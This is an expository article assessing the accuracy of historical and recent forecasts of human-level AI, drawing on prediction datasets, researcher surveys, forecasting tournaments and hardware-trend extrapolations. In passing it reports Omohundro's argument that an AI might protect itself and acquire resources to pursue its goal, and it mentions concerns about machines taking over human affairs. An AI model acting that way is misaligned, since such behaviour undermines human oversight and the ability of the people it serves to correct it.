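Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been predicting this "within thirty years" for three decades, so Vinge gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based his prediction mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he said the superhuman intelligence might come from computer networks or enhanced human brains instead of AI.

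In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, but most people at the time would have agreed. The 2030 date is more informative, and it is still four years away. He also predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, and whether he was right depends on whether the methods in use by then turn out to be enough to create it.

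Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept to nearly the same date for much longer than most forecasters. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. He then gave a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. In an interview at about the same time, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He based these dates largely on the growth of computing power.

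In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines it as a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people typically can. That may be easier to achieve than the human-level intelligence he was asked about in 2011, so he may have kept the date partly by forecasting something easier. Only his 10% forecast for 2018 can be scored so far. Its Brier score is 0.01, which anyone who doubted the technology would have matched.

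### How late the fulfilled predictions were

The table uses a generous and a strict reading of each prediction that has come true or arguably has.

| Prediction | Due | Generous reading | Strict reading | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: imitation game | About 2000 | 2014 | 2025 | 14 to 25 |
| Simon and Newell: chess | 1967 | 1997 | 1997 | About 30 |
| Simon and Newell: theorem | 1967 | 1996 | 2026 | 29 to 59 |
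| Simon and Newell: music | 1967 | 1997 | Disputed | 30 or more |
| Minsky: most of intellect | 1992 to 1997 | 2026 | Disputed | About 30 or more |

Dividing the time a development took by the time the forecaster allowed gives a fairer comparison than counting years of delay, which understates how badly the short forecasts did. For Turing the ratio is 75 / 50 = 1.5. For chess it is about 39.5 / 10, or nearly 4, and for the theorem it is between 3.9 and 6.9. Turing allowed decades for programming and teaching, whereas Simon and Newell expected the pace of the first few years to continue.

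The average of these delays understates how optimistic the forecasters were, because it includes only predictions that eventually came true. It leaves out Simon's forecast that machines would do any work, which is already 46 years overdue, and Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, which is 26 years overdue.

### Which tasks turned out to be hard

Forecasters can get dates wrong by being too hopeful about the pace of research. Misjudging difficulty is more serious, because it puts developments in the wrong order and makes early successes look more important than they are. Chess is the clearest case. Many early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence, but when Deep Blue won, it could do nothing except play chess. Simon and Newell were wrong about the date, and anyone who expected general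 intelligence to follow soon after misjudged the victory's significance.

Armstrong and colleagues find the same problem in the proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organizers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer. Computers were already doing arithmetic that only skilled people could do, so understanding a sentence, which any child can do, did not look especially difficult. The roboticist Hans Moravec later became known for observing that tasks people find easy are often the hardest for machines.

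Armstrong and colleagues call the Dartmouth predictions very wrong, though plausible at the time. That is harsh on what the organizers wrote, since they promised only an advance. Newell and Simon brought their theorem-proving program to the workshop, and it was a significant advance by most standards, although they had written it beforehand. The criticism fits the organizers' apparent belief that the methods that worked for logic would also work for language. Getting machines to handle language took nearly seventy years and a different approach, in which they learn from enormous amounts of text.

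In 1962, Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution had taken billions of years to produce a baby and only a million of those years had gone into human forms. He thought people could then probably build a machine with the intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and that going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. He was right that a lizard's abilities are harder to reproduce than they look, but wrong to expect machines to match them first. Machines have already proved major theorems, while no one has built a robot that can look after itself as well as a lizard does.

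Two of the other case studies by Armstrong and colleagues concern philosophical arguments that give no dates. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer following rules could produce perfect Chinese without understanding any of it. He put no limit on what computers could do, but Armstrong and colleagues inferred from his intuitions that a team building a machine from brain-like components should pass the Turing test before a team using standard computers. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge this prediction. The systems that have since passed run on standard digital chips, which counts against it, although their neural networks are loosely modelled on brains.

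The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI built to win at chess might try to protect itself and gain resources, because both would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues find strong support for the claim that this could happen, but say that more assumptions are needed to show that it very probably would. Their remaining case study examines Kurzweil's forecasts, which he based on trends in computing.

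Armstrong and colleagues also separate problems that yield to hard work from problems that need a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long hard work will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. As an example, they asked how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, would be solved. Mathematicians had no good answer in 2014, and the proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI. If researchers can now get some insights by running more computation, those insights depend partly on hard work and money, which makes them a little easier to forecast.

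## Collected predictions, expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Famous predictions such as Simon's and Good's are the ones historians chose to repeat. To find out what people typically expected, researchers have collected published predictions in bulk and polled AI specialists. They have also run forecasting tournaments with agreed rules for deciding who was right. The tournaments give the best evidence about accuracy, but for AI they cover only a few years so far.

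### Ninety-five published predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They worked for the Singularity Institute, a California research organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. This took some judgment, because "within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a date 30 years away.

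The predictions often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and colleagues returned to the data in 2014 and found a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding dates beyond 2100. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. One cynical explanation for this cluster is that the horizon is short enough to make a researcher's work seem important but long enough that nobody will prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

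They also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed had similar horizons to the rest, and suggested that newer predictions might share their errors. But only predictions with horizons short enough to end by 2012 could have failed by then. A 40-year prediction from 1985 could not have been among the failures, however bad it was, so the comparison provides little evidence about longer forecasts.

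AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, later cleaned up the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the group removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65. For each one, the group recorded the first year by which the person implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, rather than a midpoint. The median of these years was 2037.

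If forecasters were gradually closing in on a fixed date, their horizons should have shrunk by about a year every year. They hardly changed, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a prediction and its horizon. However, most of the predictions came from a period of about twenty years, which is too short to reveal much of a trend. The clearest difference was among the six predictions from before 1980, which all had horizons below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is

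0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016.

The earliest published predictions were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones.

Muehlhauser (2016) warns against drawing strong conclusions from any of these patterns, because about 70% of the 65 predictions came from only three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had links to the last two groups, since one of the futurists had co-founded it and it had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. People with friends in machine learning might have found quite different predictions.

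### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala's most discouraging result, that experts and non-experts made almost the same predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Armstrong and Sotala agree. They had reported that 34% of 62 expert predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of 33 non-expert predictions.

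The spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, and to have counted the 62 entries marked "expert authority" as the experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Good, Moravec, Brooks, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber were in both groups. The faulty comparison also appears in the 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues.

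The table groups the predictors by occupation instead. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on general human-level AI. The percentages come from Armstrong's new analysis, and the median dates come from AI Impacts.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
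| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000, but AGI researchers were noticeably more optimistic than other AI researchers. Studying general AI may make people optimistic, but it is at least as likely that people who expect it soon are more willing to spend their careers on it.

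A larger comparison in 2017 also found a difference between experts and non-experts. More than 300 specialists in AI and robotics and about 500 interested non-experts estimated when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2039 among non-experts and 2061 among AI specialists. Neither date has arrived, so we can't yet tell whether the experts' forecasts were more accurate.

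There are good reasons to doubt that experts can predict machine intelligence well. Armstrong and Sotala cite psychological research showing that experts judge best when problems repeat and they learn the answer quickly. A weather forecaster learns every day whether it rained, but a researcher who predicts human-level machine intelligence will learn the answer at most once, and probably too late to improve. Armstrong and Sotala therefore advise experts to divide the problem into parts and build models that they can test along the way.

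### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Another common suspicion is that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher. She is said to have plotted public predictions of uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer, and found that each person expected it around the time they turned 70. According to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

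If the law held for human-level AI, older people would expect it sooner, and each extra year of age would shorten the horizon by about a year. In the cleaned-up collection, the correlation between age and horizon was −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the law by estimating how long 55 predictors would live, and only 12 of them expected AI within five years of their own deaths. In another check, which assumed that everyone lives to 80, 31 of 65 predicted dates fell before the predictor's death and 34 after it.

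The law does not hold for predictions of human-level AI, at least in this collection. It could still hold for predictions of uploading, which would save a person's life directly if it worked. AI Impacts takes the result as evidence against wishful thinking in general, which goes a little further than the data support. A researcher who hopes to become rich or famous would want AI to arrive in mid-career, and a test based on lifespans could easily miss that bias.

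### The poll of 1972

People who publish predictions often have something surprising to say, while surveys also reach people who would never have bothered to publish. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and sets of interviews with published predictions from similar groups. About half of the seven gave later dates than the published predictions, and the typical difference was around a decade.

The oldest known survey on machine intelligence is a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about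 half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

Nearly 60% of these computer scientists were too optimistic, since their predictions had run out by 2022, 50 years after the poll. The rest may still be right. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the median answer, about 50 years, was a longer wait than most later surveys found. Yet the poll came only 16 years after the Dartmouth workshop, when the field was supposedly at its most hopeful. All six published predictions from before 1980 had horizons under 30 years, so the famous optimists were probably more confident than their colleagues.

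### Three surveys of AI researchers

No comparable poll followed for about three decades. The best-known modern series began in 2016, when Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a survey of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

All three surveys defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They asked other respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

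| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task: even chance by | Every occupation: even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date by which machines could do every task barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues also expanded the 2023 survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the others, so the larger sample does not explain the change.

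These dates come from an average across respondents and are not the answer of a typical researcher. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Individual answers varied enormously, and respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task considerably sooner than those who had studied in North America.

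The wording of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had assigned people to the two versions at random, so this difference came from the questions. It is larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023 that attracted so much attention, though answers to both versions did move earlier.

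### Every task and every occupation

The gap between the last two columns of the table is even stranger. Respondents put the date for every occupation later than the date for every task, by 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. But occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can presumably do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

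Few individuals contradicted themselves, because Grace and colleagues put each question to a different group. But they chose both groups at random, so the answers should have been similar if the groups had understood the questions in the same way.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. Some people asked about occupations may also have thought of whole careers, including responsibilities and personal relationships, while some asked about "every task" may have thought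 of tests that a computer could pass.

It is hard to say whether asking about every task or every occupation gives the better forecast. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own area had progressed toward human-level performance since they joined it. At that pace, the rest would take a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for every task and far from the 93 forecast for every occupation. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder than the work already done, a mistake that early AI researchers made. A single date quoted from these surveys is hard to interpret without knowing which question it answers.

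### Survey milestones that have come due

The respondents also gave dates for narrower tasks, and some of those dates have now passed. The table compares what happened with the dates by which respondents to the 2016 survey gave each task an even chance of being feasible. In that survey, a task counted as feasible even if nobody had turned it into a product.

| Milestone | Even chance by (2016 survey) | Outcome |
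|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | 2019, if beating leading professionals counts |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Late; robots could fold laundry in 2024, but slowly |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | About 2022 | Late; a 2019 program reached the top league but did not play from video |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | True for major languages by then |
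| Write simple Python programs from a description | About 2024 | About two years early |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | 2025, about 25 years early |

When a good forecaster gives dates by which events have a 50% chance of happening, about half of the events should happen before those dates and half after. By that standard, the short-range forecasts did fairly well. Researchers overestimated how quickly robots would improve and underestimated progress in writing, programming and, above all, mathematics. The largest miss by far was the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics exam for university students.

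Researchers surveyed in 2023 were still too cautious about mathematics. They gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible for AI within ten years. The six exceptions included proving theorems good enough for leading journals and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those seven, was proved with the help of AI only three years after the survey.

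Comparing the surveys with each other is a poor way to find such errors. Grace and colleagues kept asking about every old task, including those that machines could arguably do already. Respondents could only give future dates, so the dates for such tasks kept moving later. Of 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, but this is not good evidence that progress had disappointed researchers.

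The newest surveys include more questions about AI's effect on the economy. One published in March 2026 covered academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, successful forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%. The growth forecasts will be easier to score than a predicted date for human-level machine intelligence, because governments publish growth figures every quarter.

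### Forecasts of world politics over 25 years

Very few forecasting tournaments have lasted long enough to test long-range forecasts. One exception is the study of world politics by Tetlock and colleagues, in which specialists and generalists gave probabilities in 1988 and 1997. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-run advantage. This is encouraging for long-range forecasting because it suggests that knowledge of some subjects remains useful for decades.

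The result depends heavily on a few rare events, however. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for histories that did not happen. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war before then would have wiped it out. A simplified case shows why scores can be so fragile. Suppose that one forecaster gives each of 20 countries a 2% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, and another gives each a 10% chance. If no country or only one does so, the first forecaster has the better Brier score. If two do, the scores are

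(18 × 0.02² + 2 × 0.98²) / 20 ≈ 0.096 and (18 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 20 = 0.090,

and the second forecaster wins. One extra event in 25 years reverses the ranking.

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, such as national borders, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. AI has changed much faster in recent years, so the study gives little reason to expect the same success in forecasting AI.

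### The 2022 tournament

Most forecasting tournaments have had much shorter horizons. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored one on world events, with questions that mostly resolved within about a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits it with showing that careful scoring can identify people who forecast much better than others. These people became known as superforecasters.

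Forecasters have done less well on AI. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI models would score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time got 6.9% right. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score was 50.3%. Over the next two years of Steinhardt's experiment, his forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform underestimated progress the most.

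The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a larger tournament in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists discussed threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

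| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated progress. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030, ten and five years too late for an event that came three years after the forecasts.

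These four questions concern closely related abilities, and the same rapid improvement in language models decided all of them, so the specialists' lead might reflect one good judgment about language models instead of four separate successes. Across the subjects in the tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

The forecasters expected too much progress in green technology, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A single correction, such as adding ten years to every date, would have improved their climate forecasts but made their AI forecasts worse.

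The institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individually, neither superforecasters nor specialists beat the formulas. The median forecast of the whole group was more accurate by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

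In 2025 the institute also set up a standing panel of experts who regularly answer new questions about AI. In the first results, the experts expected faster progress than the public but slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Because the same people keep answering, the institute will eventually be able to compare their long-range forecasts with their track records.

### One-year forecasts and *AI 2027*

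People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Most had come from its newsletter or its posts on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

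| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
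| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right for research problems and mathematics, 20 percentage points too low for computer security, and about seven points too high for fixing software. Some of the starting scores were already out of date because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best results on mathematics and software.

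The largest error was in forecasting revenue, which was nearly twice what respondents predicted, even though most of them expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Epoch AI notes that the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents assumed would have led to at most $19.2 billion. Respondents underestimated revenue but greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

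They also had trouble with OpenAI's official ratings of the dangers of its models. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but many forecasters had underestimated how much a model could help a beginner with biology.

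The AI Futures Project, which helped write Epoch AI's analysis, had published a much more detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass human abilities. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by the middle of 2025. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. Agents had passed 65% on OSWorld by then, so that prediction was at most about six months early.

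The scenario's forecasts for these two benchmarks were therefore somewhat too optimistic, but much closer than the 2022 superforecasters had been on theirs. They were also much easier to make, since they looked only a few months ahead. The scenario's central prediction, that AI will match the best human programmers in early 2027 and lead to superhuman intelligence around the end of that year, cannot be checked yet. Some of its authors expected this to take longer than the scenario describes. One of them, Eli Lifland, has given a median date of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence.

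### From four years to fifty

So far, there is little sign that the people who are most accurate about the next few years also have the best views about the next fifty. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions barely correlated with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The most accurate quarter did not hold noticeably different views from the least accurate. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later.

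Part of the reason is that forecasters with different long-range views often disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards general AI. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland on this point with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that general AI is several decades away. Two people could make identical, correct forecasts for every benchmark next year and still differ by decades about when machines will do all human work, so their benchmark record would not show which of them to believe.

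Short periods also reward people for expecting little to change. Suppose there is a constant 2% chance each year of a discovery that transforms a field. Someone who ignores that possibility will be right 98% of the time over one year and about 92% of the time over four. Over fifty years, the chance that no such discovery happens is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the same habit will usually lead to the wrong answer. Four years of results would hardly distinguish this forecaster from one who understood the risk. The simple formula that assumed no change performed well in the 2022 tournament for much the same reason, but nobody would use it to describe the world of 2076.

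Forecasters who do well while language models improve rapidly may simply expect rapid improvement in everything. If progress then slows, their good record will have come from one favourable period. Distinguishing skill from this kind of luck requires results from both fast and slow periods, and AI forecasters with published probabilities have not yet been through a long slow one.

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%. The answers will extend the tournament's track record from about three years to eight.

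## Forecasts made by extending measured trends

In the 2022 tournament, even the combined forecast of all the participants did no better than a formula that continued current trends. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future, so researchers can also test it on old data instead of waiting decades to check new forecasts. They have tested it mostly on the costs of technologies. Forecasters who use it to predict when machine intelligence will arrive also have to guess how much computing a mind requires, which they cannot learn from price data.

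### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = A e^(−rt),

where A is the starting cost, r the rate of decline and t the time in years. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936. He thought cost fell by a constant percentage each time total production doubled:

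cost = B x^(−w),

where x is the number of units ever made and B the cost of the first one. If w is 1/3, each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 21%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and four other rules on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. For each past year, they fitted every rule to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

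The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If it grows at a rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with w = r/g. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and their forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

The laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly surged or stopped. Under Wright's law, progress depends on how much people make, so anyone who extends a computing trend for fifty years may be assuming that people will keep buying ever more computers.

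### How the errors grow

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives how large the errors in such forecasts should be. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and looks t years ahead. If each shock has variance K², the shocks of the next t years add K²t to the variance of the forecast. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year. After t years it adds K²t²/m. The total is

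variance = K²(t + t²/m).

If a technology's cost typically strays about 10% from its trend in a year (K = 0.1) and the trend is estimated from 20 past changes, the variance at ten years is 0.01 × (10 + 5) = 0.15. The standard deviation is 0.39, or a factor of about 1.5 in cost. At fifty years the variance is 0.01 × (50 + 125) = 1.75, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 3.8. Most of the error comes from shocks at ten years and from a wrong estimate of the slope at fifty.

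In 6,391 test forecasts, the squared errors were about twice what this formula gives, because years of fast progress tend to follow one another. Doubling the variance raises the fifty-year factor from 3.8 to about 6.5. Farmer and Lafond tested only horizons of up to 20 years, so the fifty-year figure is an extrapolation. At the longer horizons they tested, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

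Their sample probably also makes the method look better than it is. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They based this choice on each full series, including the years they then pretended to forecast. A forecaster in the 1950s could not have known to include solar power and exclude nuclear power.

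Farmer and Lafond also forecast future prices for solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast for 2024 was about $0.27 a watt. Chinese factories were selling modules for around $0.10 a watt that year, which was far lower but still inside the forecast's 95% range.

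When a technology's price falls quickly, a forecast can be far off on price but only a few years off on date. In 38 years of data, the logarithm of transistor prices fell by 0.50 a year, with K = 0.24. For a fifty-year forecast, the formula gives a price error of a factor of about 13, but transistor prices fell by that factor roughly every five years. If the trend held, a forecast made half a century ahead could predict the date of a given transistor price to within a decade.

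### Moravec's brain-equivalent computer

To turn a hardware trend into a date for machine intelligence, a forecaster needs a requirement. If a machine needs R operations a second, today's affordable machines manage C, and the figure doubles every D years, the wait is

D × log₂(R / C).

If R / C is 100,000, the wait is about 25 years with a doubling time of 18 months and about 42 years with a doubling time of 30 months. A tenfold error in R lengthens or shortens the wait by 3.3 doubling times, however good the price data are.

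Moravec spent three decades estimating R. While working on computer vision in the early 1970s, he found that his laboratory's machine was far too slow even for that. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The table follows *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), his own account of how his estimates changed.

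| Period | Operations a second | Basis | Expected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching events in the brain | A project on the scale of Apollo, in about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | The same | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | The retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

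Moravec's forecast from the late 1970s was right about the trend in computing speed, but its estimate of the speed needed for human-level intelligence was doubtful. He thought a supercomputer could reach 10¹² operations a second in about 20 years if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. A machine at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reached that speed in December 1996. By then Moravec had raised his estimate of the speed needed, and no program on any computer came close to human intelligence.

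Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the last calculation in the table. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴. But by the article's figures, it has only 1,000 times as many neurons. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹², a hundredth as much. With a doubling time of 18 months, the forecast date would have been ten years earlier.

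Moravec also argued that Deep Blue supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its chess chips did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence.

Moravec expected cheap machines to have enough computing power to match a person in the 2020s. Grace (2015) found that computing cost about three times what his price curve implied, a small error after 18 years. A $999 graphics card released in 2025 does about 56 trillion ordinary calculations a second, and a few hundred trillion at the lower precision that AI programs often use. Moravec's hardware forecast has therefore roughly come true, but nobody can buy a card and a program that together match a person.

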